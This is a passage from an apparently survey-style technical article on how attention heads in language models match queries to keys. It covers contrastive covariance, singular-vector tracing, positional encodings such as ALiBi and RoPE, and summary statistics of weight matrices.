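A single head may apply several rules. The head that links the two tokens of years such as 1776 also attends between the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model track line width. The researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most, and the three behaviors formed separate clusters. But they found the head's cutoff at 1986 only by testing years one at a time.

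The same plot did not help explain one of the heads that pick the answer in multiple-choice questions. The head's activations formed a single cloud, and its strongest examples included sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case, a key feature for content the model had marked as relevant interacted with a query feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content, but the features differed each time.

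To see whether this was one rule or many, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These are almost at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream, so they look unrelated in a feature dictionary, but the head's weights map them to similar keys. For the head that handles years, by contrast, the nearest features to a year feature were all about years. The researchers' best guess is that the answer-picking head has a single, general job, but they aren't convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and can't yet describe the job precisely enough to test it on every text.

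### Subtracting mismatches from matches

For the country head, the researchers first guessed a relation and then checked its geometry. Contrastive covariance, the method that Lee and colleagues introduced, also starts from a guess, but it returns the directions that the relation uses. The researcher chooses a property and collects many queries $q$, each with two keys. One key, $k^+$, matches the query on that property. The other, $k^-$, doesn't match, but is otherwise comparable. The method then averages the products of query and key coordinates in each condition and subtracts:

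$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^+)^T\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^-)^T\right]$$

A head with two dimensions shows why this works. Let the query be $(z_1, z_2)$, the matching key $(z_1, t)$ and the mismatched key $(-z_1, t)$. Each symbol is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $z_1$ is independent of the other two. Products such as $z_1 t$ then average to zero, while $z_1 z_1$ is always 1. If $c$ is the average of $z_2 t$,

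$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & c \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & c \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second property contributes equally to both conditions, so its contribution cancels. The singular value decomposition (SVD) of $\Delta C$ is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a query direction, a key direction and a size, called the singular value. Lee and colleagues estimate the rank, the number of dimensions the relation occupies, by counting how many pieces they need to capture 99% of the matrix's total squared size. The query directions of those pieces span the relation's subspace for queries, and the key directions span its subspace for keys. The example has one piece, which uses the first coordinate of both vectors.

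They tested the method on the heads they had trained to find a position from two hidden codes, where they knew the right answer. The heads had 8 or 16 dimensions, and the codes had between 2 and 12 entries. When both codes fit in the head together, the method recovered the length of each. For a code with three entries, each plus or minus one, the queries and keys projected onto the recovered subspace fell on the eight corners of a cube, and the two sets of corners lined up.

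When the codes together needed more dimensions than the head had, superposition made the estimated ranks wrong. Even when the head had enough dimensions, the method returned each code as a single unit because the researchers' contrast treated it as one, but the head compared the code's entries separately.

### Which box is the jam in?

Lee and colleagues then studied Meta's Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen 3-4B Instruct, starting with heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. In Llama, the contrasts for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank 1. Together, the five directions gave a subspace in which queries and keys for the same category lined up. Swapping the parts of two keys that lay in this subspace moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal much more effectively than swapping random parts of the same size. The swap didn't move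 all the attention, so these heads also use something that the contrast missed.

Their second case was binding, the problem of keeping track of which things go together. A prompt places nine objects in nine boxes, such as the jam in box Z, then asks which box the jam is in. A model could use order, selecting the second box because the jam came second, or it could look for the box that goes with the word "jam". To isolate the first rule, the researchers contrasted the box whose position matched the queried object's with the other boxes. To isolate the second, they replaced the queried object throughout the prompt, so that "the jam is in box Z" became "the pen is in box Z".

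Nine heads in Llama attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. In these heads, the order rule's subspace usually had rank 2 or 3, and the word rule's had rank 9 or 10. Swapping the keys' components in either subspace moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping components in random subspaces of the same ranks had almost no effect. So these heads combine two rules that give the same answer on an ordinary prompt.

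Because scores are linear in the query, the researchers could also use the subspaces to split each score into contributions from the query's order part, its word part and a remainder. In one example, the word part contributed more than the order part, and some of the score remained unexplained. The order part also gave some score to the wrong box, which the final attention pattern would not have shown. If the two subspaces overlap, the split depends on which one the researchers remove first, because the shared part counts towards that one.

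*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies what happens when the text changes a binding. For example, the text puts the rabbit in box R and the sock in box S, swaps their contents, and then asks about box R. The models tested seem to keep the original pairings and apply the swap only when they retrieve the answer. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, 38 of 672 heads were enough to reach an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of heads.

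One group of these heads selects the place to read from. Copying the group's attention patterns from a prompt whose answer was in a different place raised the original prompt's score for the object in that place by 6.79. Copying patterns from a prompt with different objects in the same places raised the new object's score by only 0.26. The information that ties a box to its contents was clear in both the queries and the keys of the Gemma models, but mainly in the keys of the Llama models. A method that looks for matching subspaces in queries and keys may therefore work better on some model families than on others.

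A fact's place in a list can also become a feature in the residual stream. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", and measured how the vector at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Zhou averaged this change over many lists and added it to the vector for a new list of four facts with other names. Qwen2.5-7B then answered with the fact in the chosen place in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Adding random vectors of the same length produced that answer in at most 0.01% of cases.

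The direction represents a fact's position in the text, not a name's. After "Alice and Bob eat the apple", Carol is the third name but the subject of the second fact, and the vectors for questions about her were nearly always closer to the average for second facts than to the average for third facts. So the list of features does include "the second fact". But when Zhou computed the same vector from questions without any facts, it never selected the right fact. The model has already matched the name in the question with a name in the text by the time the direction exists, so the direction doesn't explain how the model matches them.

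### Reading the channels from the weights

A researcher can only contrast properties that come to mind. Another family of methods takes its candidate directions from the QK matrix itself. The SVD writes the matrix as

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T$$

where the query directions $u_k$ are all at right angles to one another, as are the key directions $v_k$. The attention score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i^T u_k)(v_k^T x_j)$$

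so a term is large only if the query contains $u_k$ and the key contains its partner $v_k$. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such terms. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, set aside the largest group of terms that added up to zero or less, and found that what remained was typically 20 terms or fewer and often only 2 or 3.

Different relations needed different numbers of terms. A head that attends to the previous token mostly used one term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used a broad range of them. This makes sense because detecting a repeat requires comparing everything that distinguishes one token from another.

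When only a few terms in a score are active, it is easier to find out which earlier heads influenced it. Nearly every earlier head writes something into the subspaces that a later head reads, so counting every head that does so would include most of the model. Franco and Crovella instead measured what each earlier head had written along the few directions in use. They did this for 256 sentences like the one about Mary and John, working backwards from the heads that copy the name. Removing almost any of the connections they tested made the model worse at the task, and strengthening a connection made it better. These changes were small, generally leaving the residual stream vector with a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the original.

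They also compared the most frequent connections with the circuit that earlier researchers had found for this task by swapping activations between prompts. The trace included 69% of the heads in that circuit, and 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to it. It's hard to say how many of the others were errors, since the earlier circuit may have been incomplete.

A sequel, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* by Franco and Crovella (2025), defined the goal more strictly as finding the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. To account for competition between tokens, the method subtracts the average score of the other tokens from the token's score. It uncovered signals that control when a head attends at all. As Franco and Crovella explain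 in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, these signals produce attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a head's surplus attention. A list of concepts in the text might well omit such signals.

ACC++, described in the previous section, gives the signals short descriptions. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", Franco and colleagues found that four heads in GPT-2 Small wrote a signal at "Kelly" with the description "second item in a parallel pair". Another head wrote the same signal at "to", and the name-copying head attended from "to" to "Kelly" because the two signals matched. When the answer is the first name, the name-copying head relies on broader cues about parallel structure instead.

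In mGPT, a multilingual model, the same components handled this task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between those components were language-specific. Circuits differed more between more distantly related languages (correlation 0.88, but from only six language pairs). A diagram of which heads connect to which would not show either difference.

### Why a singular vector might be a feature

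These traces assume that the singular vectors of a QK matrix correspond to features, which the definition of the SVD doesn't guarantee. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella studied when the assumption holds in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026). They trained a small network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, together with an attention head that had to attend whenever the query contained one particular feature and the key contained another. The head ended up with a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two features.

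They also proved a more general result. Let $x_1$ be the query feature and $X$ the matrix whose columns are all the features that can occur in queries. After training, the head's query-side singular vector is proportional to

$$(XX^T)^{-1} x_1$$

and a matching formula holds for keys. If the features are spread evenly over all directions, $XX^T$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the singular vector points exactly along the feature. Otherwise it tilts. Suppose $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and the only other feature is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to the other feature, so that feature can't trigger the head by accident. But its cosine similarity with $x_1$ is only 0.8. A singular vector is thus the direction along which the head reads a feature, and this can differ from the direction in which the model stores it. When the researchers made the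 features in their small network about as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average similarity stayed above 0.75.

Singular vectors are orthogonal, so several features can each align with a different one only if the features are orthogonal too. In the small network, training made the features that the head used orthogonal to one another.

In a real language model, nobody knows the true features in advance, so the researchers tested whether a few terms account for most of a score, as they should if the alignment holds. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the heads involved in the task with the two names typically needed only 1 to 4 terms, and fewer as training went on. The largest terms often had some of the smallest singular values, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few dominant singular values don't explain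 the result. This is good evidence that the directions matter to the head's computation, but weaker evidence that each one represents a concept a person would recognize.

Some matching rules don't have unique singular vectors. The identity matrix from the two-token example has two equal singular values, so any pair of perpendicular directions works equally well, and the SVD can't single out the two tokens. A head may also need to match more features than it has dimensions, which may well happen when it compares a great many countries with their cities. When this happened in the small network, most singular vectors still aligned with features, but the least important features had to share a vector.

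### What a researcher has to supply

| method | needed in advance | result | main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| contrastive covariance | a property to contrast, and prompts that isolate it | the size and subspace of one relation | finds only what someone thought to ask |
| QK attribution | a trained dictionary with labeled features | pairs of named features | leaves out what the dictionary failed to rebuild |
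| singular-vector tracing | the weights and a prompt | directions in use, and which components wrote them | someone still has to label the directions |

The contrast is the hardest of these inputs to supply because it already requires a hypothesis. If a researcher had contrasted cities with other words, the country head would have appeared to be a head for places. The advantage is that the researcher knows what the subspace means from the start, whereas a language model has to describe signals from ACC++ afterwards and fails for many of them. HeadVis relies on a dictionary of 10 million features, and the researchers still needed their own sentences to find the rule about foreign cities.

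The arbitrary split between query and key weights also affects the methods differently. Inserting an invertible matrix $R$ between the two, as in the first section, leaves the singular vectors of the QK matrix unchanged, but changes the contrastive matrix from $\Delta C$ to $R\,\Delta C\,R^{-1}$. This preserves the contrastive matrix's exact rank but not its singular values, so the number of pieces needed to reach 99% can depend on a choice that doesn't affect the model. Small differences in rank, such as 9 versus 10, therefore mean little.

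Lee and colleagues would like to decompose queries and keys without first choosing a contrast, but they expect the results to be hard to interpret. Two components might both make a head attend to the same token, as the order rule and the word rule do, so observing where the head attends would not tell them apart.

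## How does the distance between words enter the computation?

The heads that find the jam's box rely partly on the order in which the text lists the objects. But the score $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ does not itself depend on order. In the first layer, where each vector represents a single token, shuffling the earlier tokens rearranges their scores without changing the values. If "the" occurs one token back and again ten tokens back, both get the same score, so a head that uses only this score cannot reliably attend to the previous token. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues proved this with repeated tokens in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024). Later layers could in principle recover positions, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier ones, but most language models also supply position directly.

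### Three ways to supply position

The original transformer added a vector $p_i$ to the token embedding at each position $i$. GPT-2 does the same, with vectors it learned in training. With $x_i + p_i$ in place of $x_i$, the score has four terms, which Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026) write out for image models in *Geometry without Position?*:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j$$

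The first term compares contents and the last compares positions, so a head can attend to the previous position by giving a high score to each pair of neighboring position vectors. For a given query, the key's content and position contribute separately to the score.

Learned position vectors don't exist for positions beyond the training length. Fixed vectors built from sine waves can be computed for any position, but they hardly help a model handle longer texts. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) report in *Train Short, Test Long* that a model trained with such vectors on 512-token sequences got worse once a text exceeded that length by more than about 50 tokens.

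A second approach leaves the embeddings alone and changes the score. Google's T5 model adds a learned number that depends only on distance. ALiBi, the method that Press and colleagues introduced, subtracts a fixed penalty:

$$s_{ij} = q_i^T k_j - m\,(i - j)$$

The slope $m$ differs between heads. In a model with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. For a token ten steps back, the first head subtracts 5 from the attention score, which reduces the token's softmax weight to 0.7% of what it would have been. The last head subtracts 0.04, which leaves 96%. Within each head, every word at the same distance gets the same penalty.

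The third approach, rotary position embedding (RoPE), encodes position by multiplication rather than by addition as the other two do. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as the de facto standard for large models.

### Rotating queries and keys

RoPE splits a query's $d$ numbers into $d/2$ pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $i$ it turns the arrow of pair $c$ by the angle $i\,\theta_c$, and it does the same to the keys. Let $R^i$ be the matrix that performs all the turns for position $i$. Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, so

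$$s_{ij} = (R^i q_i)^T (R^j k_j) = q_i^T R^{\,j-i} k_j = x_i^T \left( W_Q^T R^{\,j-i} W_K \right) x_j$$

The score depends on the two positions only through their difference. It is still a bilinear form, but the matrix in brackets changes with distance. In effect, the head has one QK matrix for keys one step back, another for keys two steps back, and so on. The plain product $W_Q^T W_K$ is the matrix for distance zero.

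The first pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before. In the standard version, the slowest pair turns by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token.

To see what one pair contributes, let the query's arrow have length $a$ and angle $\alpha$, and the key's arrow length $b$ and angle $\beta$. If the key is $\Delta$ steps back, the contribution is

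$$a\,b\,\cos\!\big(\theta \Delta - (\beta - \alpha)\big)$$

This is largest when the rotation over the distance, $\theta\Delta$, cancels the difference between the two angles. Suppose the pair turns by 1 radian per token, both arrows have length 1, and the key's angle exceeds the query's by 1 radian. The contribution is then $\cos(\Delta - 1)$, which peaks one token back:

| distance back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
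|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **score** | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | −0.65 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

The pair completes a full turn every 6.3 tokens, so the score at distance 7 is almost as high as at distance 1, and at distance 45 it is 0.9998. Longer arrows would raise all the peaks together, so a head that used only this frequency could not easily distinguish the previous token from several others.

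Suppose a second pair turns by 0.1 radians per token and also peaks one step back. It adds 1 at distance 1, 0.83 at distance 7 and −0.31 at distance 45. If the two arrow lengths in each pair multiply to 10, the token seven steps back gets 67% as much attention as the previous token with the fast pair alone, and 12% with both pairs. The two pairs nearly line up again at distance 64, so suppressing that peak requires a third, even slower pair.

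Barbero and colleagues used the same idea to construct a previous-token head. Every token gets the same key, and the query is that key turned back by one step. They proved that such a head can bring the previous token's share of attention as close to 1 as one likes, for texts up to a fixed length, and they found heads in Google's Gemma 7B that closely resemble the construction. (A model may also spread this job over several heads.)

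They also disputed an early argument for RoPE, that it makes scores fall with distance. Scores do tend to fall if the query and key are the same constant vector. But if the queries and keys are random, the average score is zero at every distance, and for any query and any distance, some key has its highest score at exactly that distance.

### Separating a head's kernel from its content

Most heads respond to both content and position. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found a way to separate their contributions in the first layer of GPT-2 Small.

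The obstacle is a step called layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard length before a head reads it. If token $t$ has the embedding $e_t$ and stands at position $j$, its key is, up to a constant factor,

$$k_j = \frac{W_K\,(e_t + p_j)}{|e_t + p_j|}$$

Both the word and the position affect the denominator, so the key is not quite a sum of one part for each. Gibson approximates it by such a sum. For a head attending from position $i$,

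$$k_j \approx C_t + P_j, \qquad C_t = \frac{W_K\,(e_t + p_i)}{|e_t + p_i|}, \qquad P_j = \frac{W_K\,(p_j - p_i)}{\sqrt{|p_j|^2 + c^2}}$$

The content part $C_t$ is the key the token would have at the current position. The positional part $P_j$ corrects for the token's actual position. Its denominator uses a typical embedding length $c$ and Pythagoras' theorem, which works because GPT-2's embeddings and position vectors are nearly perpendicular.

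The softmax turns this sum into a product. Leaving out constants,

$$A_{ij} \approx \frac{\pi_j\, g_{t_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} \pi_m\, g_{t_m}}, \qquad \pi_j = \frac{e^{q_i^T P_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i^T P_m}}, \qquad g_t = e^{q_i^T C_t}$$

The weights $\pi_j$ sum to one and form the positional kernel, the attention the head would give each position if all tokens had the same content. The content factor $g_t$ scales the weight of token $t$ by the same factor at every position.

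For example, suppose the kernel gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the tokens there have content factors of 1, 4 and 1. The products are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1.9. Dividing each product by 1.9 gives attention shares of 26%, 63% and 11%.

Gibson tested the approximation for six heads on 100 texts. It typically put about 5% of a head's attention on the wrong positions. The kernels in this layer come in three shapes. Some heads concentrate on nearby positions, some attend about equally to the whole text, and others attend widely, with weights that decay slowly with distance. The kernels mostly keep their shape as the current position moves, and they depend only weakly on the current token.

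### Neurons found from the weights and one text

The denominator in the formula for $A_{ij}$ is a weighted average of the content factors in the text. If the kernel is broad, that average covers many tokens and should change little from one passage to another, just as the average of a large sample varies less than a single draw. If the tokens were independent draws, the variance of the denominator would be about

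$$\text{Var}(g)\, \sum_j \pi_j^2$$

If a kernel is spread evenly over 100 tokens, its squared weights sum to 1/100, so the denominator varies a tenth as much as a single content factor. A kernel concentrated on one token doesn't reduce the variation. Even with a broad kernel, a few tokens can dominate the average if the content factors vary enormously.

Words in real text aren't independent, so Gibson also measured the denominators on 1,000 texts for six heads with slowly decaying kernels, using "the" as the current token. The denominators clustered around a typical value, more tightly for some heads than for others. Three of the heads respond strongly to stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), so their denominators vary with how many a text contains. For some heads, computer code produced outliers.

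If the denominators are roughly constant, the softmax no longer makes the tokens compete. Each token then adds its own fixed amount to the input of every MLP neuron in the layer, whatever else the text contains. The six heads also have similar kernels, so Gibson replaced them with a single one. Their combined input to a neuron is then approximately

$$\sum_j \pi_j\, c(t_j)$$

$c(t)$ is a sum of six terms, one for each head. Each term is what the head's OV matrix would send to the neuron if the head attended to $t$, multiplied by the content factor and divided by the denominator. Everything comes from the weights except the denominators, which Gibson took from a single "calibration text". So one can calculate $c(t)$ for every token in the vocabulary without collecting examples on which the neuron is active.

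Gibson did this with "the" as the current token, halfway through the longest text the model accepts, and kept the neurons to which at least 20 tokens made a large contribution. For neuron 704, the tokens that raised the input most included "UK", "BBC", "favour", "centre" and "behaviour", and those that lowered it most included "favor", "center", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It wasn't active on the calibration text, so searching that text for the neuron's strongest examples would have missed it. Other neurons responded to astronomy, religion or programming.

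On 1,000 other texts, the approximate input had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true input from the six heads and left a median of 14% of the true input's variance unexplained. The approximation consistently underestimated the input to the religion neuron on a Bible passage with an unusual density of stop words. Calibrating on a text from the same domain should reduce such errors.

It's harder to say how many of the selected neurons have a clear meaning. Gibson had a language model label them and told it to leave out any whose token lists looked like glitches or were offensive. Gibson also left out several that seemed to encode social stereotypes, which are presumably among those an auditor would most want to see.

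The explanation for a neuron such as 704 consists of a kernel and a list of token contributions, and no single word in the text determines the result.

The method covers only the first layer. It is simpler for T5 and ALiBi because the kernel in those models is just the softmax of the bias. On a long text, the kernel of ALiBi's steepest head puts 39% of its weight on the current token, while the kernel of its shallowest head puts 0.4% on it. Only the shallowest head's denominator is likely to be stable. Gibson left out RoPE models because they are much harder to analyze this way.

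### Fast frequencies for position, slow ones for content

Some RoPE heads have something like a kernel. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that gave on average at least 10% of their attention to one distance. They found such heads for distances from 0 to 4. On random-token prompts, most of these heads still gave their distance more than half of that average share, so the pattern depends little on what the text says.

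The reason is that in these heads the queries, the keys or both point in nearly the same direction for every token. The lengths and angles of the arrows are then almost constant, and the score is a sum of cosines that depends only on distance:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_c A_c \cos(\theta_c \Delta + \varphi_c)$$

The softmax of this sum is the head's positional kernel. The fast and medium frequencies produced the peaks, and the slow ones contributed little. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) likewise found that previous-token heads in RoPE models peak one token back and oscillate with distance.

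Barbero and colleagues had earlier proposed that models generally use fast frequencies for position and slow ones for content. In Gemma 7B, they averaged the lengths of each frequency's part of the query and key vectors, which limit how much that frequency can add to a score. These parts were much longer for slow frequencies in every layer, and fast frequencies were used mainly in the first and last layers. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out for their use of fast frequencies, one attending to the current token and the other to the previous one.

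Slow pairs suit content because distance barely affects them. A pair that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token turns by 0.1 radians over 1,000 tokens, which lowers the score of a perfect match by only 0.5%. But over a long enough text, even a slow pair turns far enough to misalign a match. To test this idea, Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models without rotating the slowest quarter of the pairs. On Wikipedia text, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly from 4.463 to 4.441. On their other dataset, perplexity didn't change, and leaving the fastest quarter unrotated instead made it slightly worse. With no rotation at all, perplexity on Wikipedia was 4.859.

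The frequencies a head uses also depend on the distance it has to cover. Wang and colleagues trained a single head to detect whether a marked token lay inside a given stretch of text. The head used lower frequencies for wider stretches, as Fourier analysis predicts. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) found the same shift to lower frequencies when the dependencies in the training data were broader.

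In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) precisely defined the distinction between attending by position and attending by content. For a given query, a head acts positionally if swapping the contents of earlier positions leaves the score at each position unchanged. It acts symbolically if the scores move with the contents. A head can do both only if all the scores are equal, so that it attends evenly to everything. Urrutia and colleagues also proved that a head close to doing both must have nearly equal scores.

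They then gave models 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", asked about one person, swapped pairs of statements, and measured whether attention stayed in place (positional) or moved with the content (symbolic). In Gemma 2 2B, heads in early layers tended to be positional and those in late layers symbolic. When they split the heads by frequency, the slow pairs of dimensions acted symbolically and the moderately fast ones positionally. They saw similar patterns in other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

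The fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which means they attended almost evenly. This seems odd because previous-token heads rely on those same frequencies. It may be because Urrutia and colleagues averaged attention over whole statements. The fastest pair completes a turn in about 6.3 tokens, roughly the length of one statement, so its peaks and troughs would mostly cancel in the average.

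These measurements are correlations. To test for cause and effect, Urrutia and colleagues trained small models with one layer, one head and a single frequency that they chose, on tasks that need position, content or both:

- In the index task, the model sees a list of symbols and then a number, and has to return the symbol at that position. Models with slow frequencies failed. The researchers proved that a purely symbolic head can't do this task.
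- In the retrieval task, the model sees pairs of a symbol and a number, then one of the symbols again, and has to return the matching pair. Models with fast frequencies failed. For a simple head of this type, purely positional behavior can't solve the task.
- In the partial induction task, the symbol has occurred more than once with different numbers, and the model has to return the latest pair. No single frequency was enough. A model with one pair that didn't rotate and one that rotated fairly slowly could do it.

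A frequency can also be too high for the index task. If the pair makes more than one full turn over the length of the list, several positions score close to the maximum, as distances 1 and 7 do in the table above.

Bayram (2026) ran a related test on trained models in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* The models had to recall a random passphrase hidden in a long text. Zeroing the 32 slowest of the 128 dimensions in every head that attends to the passphrase reduced recall from 100% to 18%. Zeroing 32 random dimensions in those heads left recall at 98%, and zeroing the slow dimensions in other heads in the same layers had no effect. Recall fell in all five models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. This supports the claim that heads that attend by content depend on the slow dimensions, but the experiment didn't test whether positional heads depend on the fast ones.

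### A preference that changes with distance

With ALiBi, a head that scores one word higher than another does so by the same margin at every distance. This is also nearly true with added position vectors, apart from the effect of layer normalization. With RoPE, the margin can change with distance, because the key vector's angle in each plane that RoPE rotates depends on the word.

Take the pair that turns by 1 radian per token again. Suppose the key of word A has an angle that makes the score peak one step back, and the key of word B has one that makes it peak four steps back. For the same query, their scores are

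| | 1 step back | 4 steps back |
|---|---|---|
| **word A** | 1 | −0.99 |
| **word B** | −0.99 | 1 |

The head favors A at one distance and B at the other. One diagonal adds up to 2 and the other to −1.98, so by the test in the first section, these scores can't be the sum of one contribution from the word and one from the distance. A single kernel multiplied by content factors can't describe such a head.

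Gibson points out that a RoPE head could in principle match repeated tokens at even positions and act as an induction head at odd ones. A preliminary look at the Pythia models didn't rule out this kind of behavior. Nobody has yet established how often trained heads do it.

There is some evidence that the mixing makes certain tasks harder to learn. In *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) removed the word's influence on the angle, so that content sets only the length of each arrow. They trained models to find, say, the letter three places to the left of "z" in a string. Models with the modified scheme got 95% right, compared with 11% for those with RoPE. The gain on ordinary text was much smaller, with perplexity falling from 15.85 to 15.45 in their largest model (774 million parameters). So if the mixing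 is a handicap, it matters mainly when a task needs content and exact position to vary independently.

It also limits what a researcher can calculate in advance. In QK attribution, the strength of the interaction between features $a$ and $c$ was $d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_c$, a fixed number. Under RoPE it becomes

$$d_a^T\, W_Q^T R^{\,j-i} W_K\, d_c$$

which is a different number at each distance. If the two features interact mainly through slow pairs, the number barely changes over hundreds of tokens, and one table of feature pairs may do for most texts. If they interact through fast pairs, it can change sign within three tokens.

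## What does a head's weight matrix reveal before any text is run?

A trained head's weight matrices are the same for every input, so researchers can study them without choosing any prompts. But their size makes them hard to study. A QK matrix in GPT-2 Small has 768 × 768 entries, almost 590,000, and the model has 144 heads. Rewriting a matrix in terms of tokens makes it easier to read but far larger. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Elhage and colleagues got tables of about 2.5 billion entries each. Researchers therefore reduce each matrix to a few numbers.

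Each singular value $\sigma_k$ of a QK matrix is the strength with which one query direction interacts with its partner on the key side. The participation ratio estimates how many of these channels matter:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}$$

The ratio is 1 if a single channel has all the strength, and it equals the number of channels if all are equally strong. In *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, O'Desky (2026) examined 9,512 heads, each with 64 to 128 dimensions, from fourteen models. The median ratio was 48.5, and fewer than 1% of heads had a ratio below 2. So hardly any head has only one channel, even though Franco and Crovella found that a given attention score often depends on just two or three.

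*Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) associates a few dominant singular values with heads that search the whole text for relevant content, and an even spread with heads that attend mainly to recent tokens and attention sinks. This pattern may not hold generally, since Franco and Crovella's previous-token head mostly used one channel and their repeated-token head used many.

### Which part carries the direction

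Any square matrix $M$ is the sum of a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $T$:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^T), \qquad T = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^T)$$

If the query and key vectors trade places, the score from $S$ stays the same and the score from $T$ changes sign.

Suppose token A attends to B, but B doesn't attend to A. With $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$, and with queries as rows and keys as columns, the matrix splits into

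$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two parts add up to ½ + ½ = 1 when A is the query and B the key, and to ½ − ½ = 0 when the roles are swapped. The symmetric part contributes the same amount in either order, and the antisymmetric part makes the score depend on which token is the query.

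Eigenvalues would not reveal this rule. Both eigenvalues of the matrix on the left are zero, although one of its singular values is 1. This is because eigenvalues measure how a direction interacts with itself, and here one token interacts with a different one.

The antisymmetric share, $\|T\|/\|M\|$, measures how directional a matrix is, where the norm $\|M\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The share in the example is $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71, but a matrix of independent random numbers has the same share on average, because the sum and the difference of two entries have the same typical size. A share of 0.71 is therefore no evidence that a head has learned a direction, and a head's share needs to be compared with that of a random matrix.

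### The eigenvalue test for copying

For the OV matrix, one can ask whether attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues combined the OV matrix with the embedding matrix $W_E$, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the last vector into scores for the next token:

$$C = W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

An eigenvector of $C$ with a positive eigenvalue is a mixture of tokens that raises the scores of that same mixture. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large majority of positive ones suggests copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied, and the researchers reached the same conclusion by reading the largest entries.

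The test can fail for individual tokens. Consider

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

where each column lists the effects of attending to one token. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers its own score by 1 and raises the other token's by 3. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues show only that a head copies on average.

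### Which heads read from which

A composition score estimates how much of one head's output a later head reads. For the later head's keys, Elhage and colleagues defined it as

$$\frac{\|W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\|}{\|W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\|\;\|W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\|}$$

The score for queries uses the transpose of the later head's QK matrix, and the score for values uses the later head's OV matrix. If the earlier head writes along a single direction and the later head's keys read along a single direction, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the two directions lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular.

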